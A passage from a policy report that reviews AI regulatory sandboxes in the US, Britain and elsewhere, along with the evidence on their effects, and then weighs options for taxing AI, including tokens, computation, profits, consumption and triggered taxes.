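| Texas | State rules named in the approval | Three years, or more for good cause | Law in force since January 2026 |
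| Federal bill | Rules of federal agencies | Ten years | Introduced in September 2025 |
| Britain's AI Growth Lab | Rules chosen for each trial | Undecided | Proposed in October 2025 |

Utah's AI office signs agreements that can reduce a firm's fines or give it time to correct a violation before the state penalises it. An agreement lasts a year, and the office can extend it once. By January 2026 the office had announced only a handful. The first, in late 2024, was with ElizaChat, which makes a mental health chatbot for teenagers.

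In March 2025 the legislature passed a law on mental health chatbots. Suppliers must tell users that they are talking to a machine, and may not sell users' health information. The office had studied the subject with clinicians and companies, so the law is a fair example of a sandbox programme shaping a rule, though this consultation probably mattered more than the sandbox test. The law passed only a few months after the ElizaChat agreement, too early for the test to have produced much evidence.

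Another Utah agreement, announced in January 2026, allows the company Doctronic to use AI to renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. Doctors first review 250 renewals in each class of medicine. If they find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. This review can expose a badly flawed system, but the state needs to keep checking a sample of renewals afterwards.

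The Texas legislature created its sandbox in a 2025 law. Participants send the state's Department of Information Resources a report every quarter on how their systems perform and what users think of them. The department must tell the legislature each year how many firms took part and recommend changes to the law. The law took effect only in January 2026, so it is too early to expect any rule to have changed as a result.

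In September 2025 Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let firms apply to the White House science office for waivers from federal regulations. A waiver would last two years, and the firm could renew it four times. If the agency responsible for the rule did not respond in time, it would be treated as having no objection, and the White House could overrule a refusal. The administration's AI Action Plan also supports sandboxes, but the bill had not left committee by the end of 2025.

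Britain's proposed AI Growth Lab would let officials suspend or change particular rules for trials in fields such as healthcare or planning. The government said that some protections, including safety, workers' rights and intellectual property, would stay in force. It took evidence on the proposal until early January 2026, and the lab would probably need Parliament to pass a law. The Financial Conduct Authority lets financial firms test AI in a "supercharged sandbox", which combines supervision with computing facilities. The medicines regulator has tested AI medical devices in its AI Airlock programme.

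### What the fintech studies found

Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024) studied whether the FCA's sandbox helped firms raise money. The FCA admitted firms in groups several months apart, so the researchers could compare each firm's funding before and after entry with that of firms that had not entered. Entrants raised 15% more capital, and their probability of raising any rose by 50%. They were also more likely to survive and to file patents. The researchers thought entry reduced the cost of dealing with regulation and reassured investors who found the firms hard to judge.

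The staggered entry makes this much better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison. The main difficulty remains that the FCA chose about a third of applicants and presumably preferred promising ones. Firms may also have applied just when they were preparing to raise money.

Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2024) re-examined the same sandbox with a method that allowed its effect to differ between groups of entrants. A single group accounted for the gain, and the overall effect was no longer statistically significant. But they also found that other fast-growing firms in the same sector raised more money after a firm entered the sandbox. If the sandbox caused that increase, comparing entrants with those firms would understate its benefit.

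Studies of other countries also disagree. Goo and Heo (2020) matched nine countries that had a sandbox with nine similar ones that did not, and found that more venture capital went into fintech in the countries with sandboxes. However, countries that open sandboxes may be friendlier to fintech in other ways. A comparison of Britain and Singapore found no clear evidence of extra funding in the first two years.

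Even the most favourable result shows only that sandboxes help firms. Investors may treat admission as a seal of approval, so a firm could raise more money even if the regulator learned nothing. A test that leads a firm to abandon a dangerous product looks like a failure for the firm but may teach the regulator a great deal. If officials report only money raised and products launched, they will have reason to admit safe, well-prepared firms whose tests teach them little.

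### What AI sandboxes have found

No evaluation of AI sandboxes matches the fintech studies, and the OECD notes that the sandboxes' impact is hard to measure. Most of the evidence is examples and interviews.

Singapore's pilot paired 17 organisations that used AI with 16 specialist testing firms. One chatbot handled questions safely in English but leaked confidential information when testers wrote to it in Mandarin. A rule that required safety tests without mentioning languages would have missed the problem. Singapore has since turned the pilot into a permanent sandbox.

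Spain ran a pilot with about a dozen high-risk systems before the EU's rules applied to them. In December 2025 its AI supervision agency published guides based on the pilot. Colombia's data protection authority drew on its own sandbox for its first guidelines on AI and personal data, issued in 2024. These are the clearest cases of officials turning a test into guidance that firms outside it can use, though neither government could say whether the guidance made products safer.

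The OECD reports that South Korea has run regulatory experiments in many sectors but still has difficulty turning their results into better rules. It also found that very strict safeguards discourage small firms from taking part.

### How a finding is supposed to reach the law

In *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*, Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) trace how test results could inform the EU's rules. They use a model from the sociologist James Coleman that is often drawn as a bathtub. In their version, the Commission puts pressure on firms to comply, and evidence from those firms should pass back up to the Commission through a middle layer of national regulators, the AI Office and standards bodies.

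Evidence from the start-up's test could follow this route in four stages. First, the start-up and the regulator work out what human oversight requires. They might begin by letting a recruiter overrule any ranking, find that recruiters almost never do, and decide that the recruiter must read the application before seeing the score. Second, they record this in the exit report. Third, the national authority includes the lesson in its yearly report to the AI Office, which compares it with lessons from other countries. Fourth, the Commission issues guidance, asks for a new technical standard, changes a detail within its powers, or proposes an amendment to the Parliament and member states.

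A finding can be lost at any of these stages. The Commission and the board of member states can read the exit report only if the firm agrees, so the report may never leave the country. Both the firm and the authority must explicitly agree before it can be published, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 57*. A firm whose product failed has good reason to refuse, so the shared reports may make the tests look more successful than they were.

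Even reports that are passed on may be impossible to compare. One authority might measure bias by the share of women shortlisted and another by the share of women wrongly rejected. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues recommend software that records each test's requirements, methods and results in a common machine-readable format and shows lawyers and engineers different views of it. The middle layer also filters the information it receives. Large companies can afford to send more experts to standards meetings, where they may push to have a vague duty interpreted as whatever is cheapest to build. Politicians may also not want to change the law.

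If a finding has a 70% chance of getting through each of the four stages, only about one in four findings will change anything. The paper is theoretical and does not measure these losses, but it shows where evaluators could look for them. Officials could follow each lesson in the exit reports and record whether it led to guidance, a standard, an amendment or nothing.

Deckenbrunnen and colleagues also argue that some legal uncertainty is useful, because if standards bodies fix the details too early, firms will just follow a checklist and nobody will learn what the duty should mean. *Testbed Europe* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) objects that constant experimentation makes the AI Act less stable. This matters to a firm that must decide today how to build a product, and perhaps more to a job applicant who wants to know her rights. A regulator could address the objection by publishing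 each interpretation as it settles, with a date for reconsidering it.

### Objections to sandboxes

Like Oregon's volunteer drivers, firms that volunteer for supervision are unlikely to be typical. Officials will learn little from a careful firm about how careless ones cut corners. But some findings don't depend on having a typical firm. If a well-advised company can't work out what a duty requires, most others won't be able to either. Regulators can also seek out the firms they need. Israel offers grants to participants, and the OECD recommends a mix of firm sizes, sectors and uses. Even so, a voluntary sandbox is a poor way to estimate how many firms will break a rule.

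Like California's test miles, small tests also miss harms that are rare or appear only at scale. A trial of a medical assistant with 1,000 patients would almost certainly miss a dangerous answer that one patient in 50,000 receives. A regulator therefore needs reports after launch, and should treat a completed test as evidence only about common problems.

Months of close work may also lead officials to adopt the firm's view, particularly if the firm understands the technology far better than they do. Supporters of sandboxes reply that firms already know the most, and that regulators who stay away will depend on them even more. Both points are reasonable. The agencies with the best records of revising their rules separated the people who assessed evidence from those who made decisions, and a sandbox could do the same. The team that helped the start-up should not decide alone whether its product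 complies, and worker or patient groups should be able to question the results.

A temporary waiver may become a permanent exemption. A firm with a ten-year waiver would build its business around it and lobby to keep it, while its competitors would still be paying to comply. An AI system would probably change greatly in that time. Utah's two-year limit is a better model. A waiver should end on a fixed date unless the regulator publishes evidence for extending it, and if the waived rule proves unnecessary, the regulator should remove it for everyone. Britain's proposal raises the same issue, because the government wants a quick way to make successful changes permanent. That would speed up learning, but only if officials are as ready to record failures as successes.

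### Questions a sandbox can answer

A sandbox works best when the harm is frequent, shows up quickly and affects people whom the firm can identify. Bias in the hiring software meets all three conditions. If it shortlists a share p₁ of men and p₂ of women, the number of each needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, using the usual 5% test of significance, is roughly:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

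For rates of 30% and 20%, this gives about 290 men and 290 women, which the start-up's trial of 2,000 applicants could easily supply. If the rates were 30% and 27%, the trial would need about 3,500 of each. The regulator should do this calculation before agreeing the plan, because a trial that is too small may find no bias even when there is some.

An AI medical assistant is also a good candidate for a sandbox. Doctors can check its advice on common complaints, and officials can learn whether patients understand its warnings and whether doctors read its summaries before approving them. But the test can't establish how often the assistant misses a very rare disease.

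Effects on jobs are much harder to test. Suppose three companies try an AI customer service system and cut a tenth of their staff. Most of those workers may soon find similar work at companies outside the trial. If every company bought the system, far fewer of those jobs would be available, and wages might fall even for people who kept their jobs. The trial would give a fairly good estimate of each company's savings but almost no information about the effect on the labour market.

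Sandboxes also can't test for rare catastrophic failures. No regulator could let a test run until an AI system helped someone cause an epidemic, and six months without an incident would prove little. Officials could use a sandbox to rehearse the response to such a failure, for instance by checking whether a developer notices a simulated attack, reports it on time and can shut the system down. The OECD's experts left open whether a regulator has staff who could supervise even that exercise at the most advanced companies.

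## Taxing AI before its economic effects are known

Most governments depend on jobs for revenue. If AI replaces many workers, a government may collect less money just when more people need its help. Several legislators want to tax AI to make up for this, although nobody knows how large the loss will be or whether there will be one. No trial can show in advance what AI will do to jobs across a whole economy.

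### The threat to tax revenue

About three-quarters of American federal revenue comes from taxes on labour, mainly income and payroll taxes, according to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026). The United States taxes capital income, such as profits and dividends, more lightly.

Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers earn 60 and owners of capital earn 40. At tax rates of 30% on wages and 15% on capital income, the government collects 24. If AI shifts 20 from workers to owners, it collects 21. The economy would have to grow by about 14% to bring revenue back to 24, and by more to also fund help for people who lost their jobs. But if the economy grew by 50% because of AI, revenue would reach 31.5, and the government might be able to fund that help without a new tax.

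Raising the tax on wages has limits. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, derive the most that a labour tax can raise as a share of output:

maximum revenue ÷ output = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how much less people work when a tax cuts their pay. If ε is 0.5, the limit is 46% of output when capital takes 40% of income, but only 18% when capital takes 80%. Korinek and Lockwood add that total wages might still rise if the economy grew enormously, even as labour's share of it shrank.

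In late 2026 there is some evidence that AI is affecting jobs, but little that it is shrinking the tax base. Anthropic's economic policy framework (2026) cites research that found weaker employment growth among entry-level workers in the American occupations most exposed to AI. Rep. Valerie Foushee's office (2026) counts 54,694 American job losses in 2025 for which AI was a stated factor, about 5% of the 1.1 million cuts that employers announced. These layoff figures are not a good measure of AI's effect, because employers may blame AI for ordinary cost-cutting or may use it to avoid hiring, which a count of layoffs misses.

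Fiscal worries about AI rest mostly on forecasts. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, told Bloomberg Government that he doubts AI will displace workers too quickly for the country to cope (*Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*).

### Possible tax bases

Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, complain that people are debating which tax to adopt before anyone has settled what a tax is for. A government might want to replace lost revenue, slow the replacement of workers, or share exceptional profits, and these aims call for different tax bases.

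| Tax base | What officials measure | Who pays | How payers could avoid it | What it might discourage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Text that a model processes, or its price | AI companies and their customers | Run a free model on their own computers | Useful as well as harmful uses of AI |
| Computation | Chips, operations or electricity | Data centre owners | Move the work abroad | Data centres and research |
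| Robots or automation | Machines, or workers laid off | Employers | Relabel machines, or hire fewer people | Productive investment, or hiring |
| Corporate profits | Revenue minus costs | Companies | Shift profits to low-tax countries | Investment, unless they can deduct its cost |
| Capital income | Dividends and gains on shares | Shareholders | Keep shares instead of selling them | Saving |
| Consumption | Household spending | Shoppers, through prices | Buy from sellers who evade the tax | Spending and work |
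| Exceptional profits | Profits above an agreed level | Companies that have promised to share them | Refuse to promise, or use an affiliate | Very little |

To bill customers, AI companies already count the tokens their models read and write, as an article in *The American Prospect* supporting a token tax points out. A government can also tax tokens in the country where people use them, an advantage that *Token Taxes* emphasises. If a British law firm replaced ten trainees with an American AI service, Britain would lose the trainees' income tax and the service's profits would arise in America, but Britain could still tax the tokens the firm bought.

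Tokens are a poor measure of value. According to The AI Daily Brief, David Friedman objects that a million tokens may contain spam or skilled legal analysis, and that Mandarin text takes two to three times as many tokens as the same text in English. Companies could also redesign their systems to split text into fewer, longer tokens.

Korinek and Lockwood would tax the tokens that consumers buy but exempt businesses. Suppose a hospital can do its scheduling with AI for 95 or with a clerk for 100. A 10% tax would raise the cost of the AI to 104.5, so the hospital would keep the clerk, the government would collect nothing and society would spend 5 more than necessary. The argument is strong if the clerk could easily find other work. If she couldn't, the hospital would save money while she lost income, and a tax on consumers alone would miss the business uses most likely to put people out of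 work.

A government can easily collect a tax on computation by using electricity as a proxy. Representative Andrea Salinas has proposed charging large data centres 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. She expects to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies 176 billion kilowatt-hours of taxed electricity. But a company can avoid the tax by running its models in another country and selling the results back.

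Korinek and Lockwood regard chips as productive capital and would mostly leave them untaxed for now. In a distant future where AI systems own most capital and reinvest the proceeds, they would tax that capital, because taxes on wages and household spending would miss most of the wealth. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly estimated at about 4%.

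*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), by João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, found that a government should tax robots until the routine workers who can no longer change occupation have retired. Uwe Thuemmel's *Optimal Taxation of Robots* (2023) found that a robot tax would bring the United States only small benefits, which became negligible as robots got cheaper. Both papers model machines that do routine work. If AI kept spreading into new occupations, one group of workers after another might be unable to adapt, and the case for a temporary tax would last longer.

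A robot tax also needs a definition of a robot, which is difficult when software can do a clerk's job. Legislators could avoid the problem by removing the tax advantage that machines already have. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimates that the United States taxed labour at more than 25%, but equipment and software at about 5% after the 2017 tax cuts. If those rates were simply added to a firm's costs, a worker who cost 100 before tax would cost 125, and a machine that cost 115 would cost about 121. The firm would buy the machine even though it used more resources.

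Governments can levy corporate income tax without defining AI, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are unprofitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax, according to Ramzanali. Larger technology companies are very profitable but can deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it. At a tax rate of 21%, deducting the cost of a $10 billion data centre cuts its owner's tax by $2.1 billion. This isn't necessarily a loophole, because the government in effect pays 21% of the cost and receives 21% of the returns. It gains nothing from an investment that only just pays for itself, but a great deal from an exceptionally profitable one.

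Korinek and Lockwood favour taxing exceptional returns because companies would have made those investments anyway. This works only if companies cannot also deduct the interest on their loans, as American companies often can, and the government compensates them for losses.

Governments can also tax the same wealth through its owners, with taxes on dividends and capital gains. American shareholders generally owe tax on a gain only when they sell, and their heirs can escape tax on gains made before they inherit. Leddy reports that the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a research group, proposes taxing the wealth as it grows or when it passes to heirs. Foreign shareholders and pension funds might still pay little. In a country where foreigners own most AI companies, a tax on residents' capital income would miss much of the gain, a problem that *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026)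 examines.

For an economy with little human work, Korinek and Lockwood mainly recommend a broad consumption tax, such as a value-added tax (VAT). A 25% consumption tax works like a 20% tax on wages and existing wealth, since either way a person with 100 can buy goods worth 80. It reaches AI profits when the owners spend them, even if the company is abroad. Poorer households spend more of their income, so the tax would take a larger share of it unless the government returned some of the money, for example through an equal payment to everyone. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that replacing all American taxes with a consumption tax would take a rate of about 37.5%.

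*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposes a voluntary alternative, in which AI companies promise in advance to share any extraordinary profits. Suppose a company promised 1% of its yearly profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, and 20% of anything above that. If world output were $120 trillion, the company would owe nothing on a profit of $100 billion and about $171 billion on a profit of $2 trillion. Companies might agree because such profits look unlikely today. But a company could refuse, earn the profits through an affiliate or try to renegotiate once it owed large sums. A public fund that owned shares in AI companies would have a firmer legal claim, and its value would also rise with the companies' success.

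### Who is proposing what

The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which Representative Greg Casar introduced in August, would tax large AI companies to pay for public jobs. According to PRIA's summary of the bill, a company would pay the larger of 2% of the market value of the tokens it processed or 3% of its revenue from AI services. The token-based tax is larger when a company's tokens are worth more than 1.5 times its AI revenue, as they might be if it offered its chatbot for free.

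The bill also covers models that anyone can download. According to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office, a company running such a model would pay the tax if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. Officials would therefore have to find out why a company employed fewer people, which is hard if it just didn't replace workers who left.

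Senator Bernie Sanders would impose a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and collect it in shares, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Senator Ron Wyden would end some tax breaks for data centres and tax their operators' gross receipts. Bill Gates supports taxes on tokens and robots.

AI companies have also proposed ideas, and their interests differ. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI suggested higher taxes on capital gains, corporate income and sustained AI-driven returns, and possibly taxes related to automated labour. A company without profits owes nothing under a profits tax, but a token tax would immediately raise the price of what it sells. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company was willing to pay a 10% token tax. Such a tax would weigh more heavily on companies whose main product is AI.

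Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) described taxes on tokens and computation as worth serious study, even though they would directly affect its revenue. In its 2026 framework, Anthropic lists levies on AI use among the options for unemployment above historical peaks, but does not yet endorse any of them. Under that approach, it would pay no such levy until the disruption was extreme. Korinek, whom the 2025 post names as a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, proposes exempting business use. This would help companies that sell AI mainly to businesses, although it follows from a standard result in tax theory from 1971.

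### When the price of a token falls

Suppose a legislature introduces a token tax when a million tokens cost $10. It could charge a fixed 10 cents per million tokens or 1% of the price. Both taxes raise the same amount per token at first, but the percentage tax raises less as AI gets cheaper.

| Price of a million tokens | Fixed 10-cent tax as a share of the price | 1% tax on a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
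| $10 | 1% | 10 cents |
| $1 | 10% | 1 cent |
| 10 cents | 100% | 0.1 cents |

The revenue from a tax on AI depends on how much more AI people use as the price falls. Suppose customers buy a trillion tokens for $10 million, or $10 per million tokens. A fixed tax of 10 cents per million tokens and a 1% tax on the price would each raise $100,000. If the price fell to 10 cents per million tokens and customers bought no more than before, the fixed tax would still raise $100,000, but the 1% tax would raise only $1,000. If customers instead kept spending $10 million in total, including tax, the 1% tax would raise about $99,000 and the fixed tax would raise $5 million. The fixed tax would then take half of their spending, and they would get half as many tokens as they would without it.

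A legislature that chooses a fixed tax assumes either that prices will fall slowly or that it will cut the rate in time. With a percentage tax, it assumes that use will grow at least as fast as prices fall, because otherwise revenue will shrink.

In March 2025 OpenAI told the American government that the price per token had fallen about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024, and that lower prices led to much more use. A fixed tax per token that began at 1% of the price would have reached 150% by mid-2024. A fixed fuel tax per gallon has the opposite problem because it loses value as prices rise.

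A tax set as a percentage of the price is safer, because a mistaken forecast then costs the government some revenue but doesn't make AI unaffordable. However, a company can hide the price, for instance by including AI in a $30 office software subscription. Casar's bill partly deals with this by basing the tax on the tokens' market value.

### Taxes that wait for a signal

A legislature can also pass a tax now but have it start, or rise, only when an indicator reaches a set level. Companies can then plan for the tax, and legislators can settle its details before the disruption begins. For example, a 2% tax on AI sales might start once labour's share of national income had stayed below 55% for a year, and end once it had stayed above 57% for a year.

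Casar's bill sets tax rates of 2% and 3% while a broad measure of unemployment is at or below 5%, and raises them when it exceeds 5%. *AI Tax Coming?* (Kumaresan, 2026) reports that Senator Brian Schatz has drafted a tax on AI revenue and a separate bill that would trigger an automatic government response if unemployment exceeded 5.5% for two consecutive quarters.

Unemployment can rise for reasons unrelated to AI. Schatz's trigger would have been met after the technology crash of 2001, in the financial crisis of 2008 and in the pandemic of 2020. Such a trigger is acceptable for a programme that helps the unemployed, because people need help however they lost their jobs, but it is a poor basis for raising a tax on AI. Unemployment can also stay low while people move into worse jobs, so Anthropic recommends watching wages, underemployment and labour's share of income as well.

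Labour's share of income also has problems as a trigger for the tax. It fell in many countries for decades before generative AI, so a trigger set just below today's level might be reached without AI. In a recession, profits often fall faster than wages, which raises labour's share and could delay the tax. Statistical agencies also revise the figures, sometimes after a tax would already have started.

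Labour's share of national output can also be a misleading trigger for a country that imports its AI. Suppose a country's output is 100, of which workers earn 60, and AI then replaces workers who earned 20. If a domestic company supplies the AI for 20, output stays at 100 and labour's share falls to 40%. If a foreign company supplies it for the same price, the payment is an import, so national output falls to 80 and labour's share is 50%. Workers lose the same amount in both cases, but a tax that starts when labour's share falls below 45% would apply only in the country with its own AI company. The importing country probably needs the tax more, since it can't easily tax the AI company's profits.

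Legislators could reduce false alarms by requiring two conditions before the tax takes effect, such as a fall in labour's share of income and a rise in AI spending in the industries that are losing jobs. That would delay the tax, and it might miss damage that AI caused in a single occupation. A percentage tax on AI sales has less need for a trigger, because it raises little money if AI remains a small business. Serena Booth, a computer scientist quoted by Casar's office, makes this argument for his bill. But if AI companies sell a great deal and few people lose their jobs, the tax would raise a lot of money without the problem it was meant to solve.

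### Measuring first or taxing early

Companies already hold many of the facts that legislators lack, so a government could require them to report those facts without imposing a tax. AI companies could report their sales by country, industry and type of customer, and large employers could report layoffs that involved AI. Osmonbekov describes several American bills to track or study AI's effect on jobs, and Casar's bill would authorise $20 million a year for federal statisticians to study it. Anthropic supports reporting requirements for AI companies, including itself.

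Sales figures would be more useful than layoff reports because auditors can check sales against invoices. Layoff reports depend on what employers say about their motives and miss jobs that employers never advertise. But neither would show how companies avoid a tax, since companies would have nothing to gain by misreporting sales. The data from Oregon's volunteer drivers had the same limitation.

A 1% tax would give companies a small reason to relabel their products to avoid it, and officials a reason to look for relabeling. Courts could settle what counts as an AI service while little money was at stake. Introducing the tax early might also avoid the usual delays in tax reform. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, notes that governments have sometimes been late to introduce new kinds of tax after major economic shifts.

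The main risk is that the first tax base becomes permanent. If a legislature taxed business use in 2027 and later decided that Korinek and Lockwood were right, it would have to give up revenue that a jobs programme depended on. Muresianu's *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel* recommends changes that make sense however AI develops, such as a shift towards taxing consumption. An early tax also wouldn't raise much. A 1% tax on $100 billion of AI sales would raise $1 billion, or about 0.02% of federal revenue.

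Countries with VAT have less need to experiment, because they already tax what consumers spend on AI. In Britain, where the rate is 20%, a £24 monthly subscription includes £4 of VAT. Governments with a VAT could ask companies to list AI sales separately on existing tax returns, much as Nevada extended its fare tax to driverless cars. Anthropic notes that 37 of the 38 OECD members, mostly rich countries, have a VAT. The United States is the exception, so it has the strongest case for a small early tax, preferably a percentage of sales to consumers.

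For taxes on computation, robots or business use of AI, it is better to start with reporting requirements, because economists still disagree about whether these taxes would do more good than harm. Starting with reports would delay any tax. If AI sales doubled every year and a legislature needed three years to pass a tax and set up its collection, sales would be eight times larger by the first payment. Legislators could shorten the delay by writing the tax's definitions into the reporting law, leaving only the rate and exemptions to decide later.
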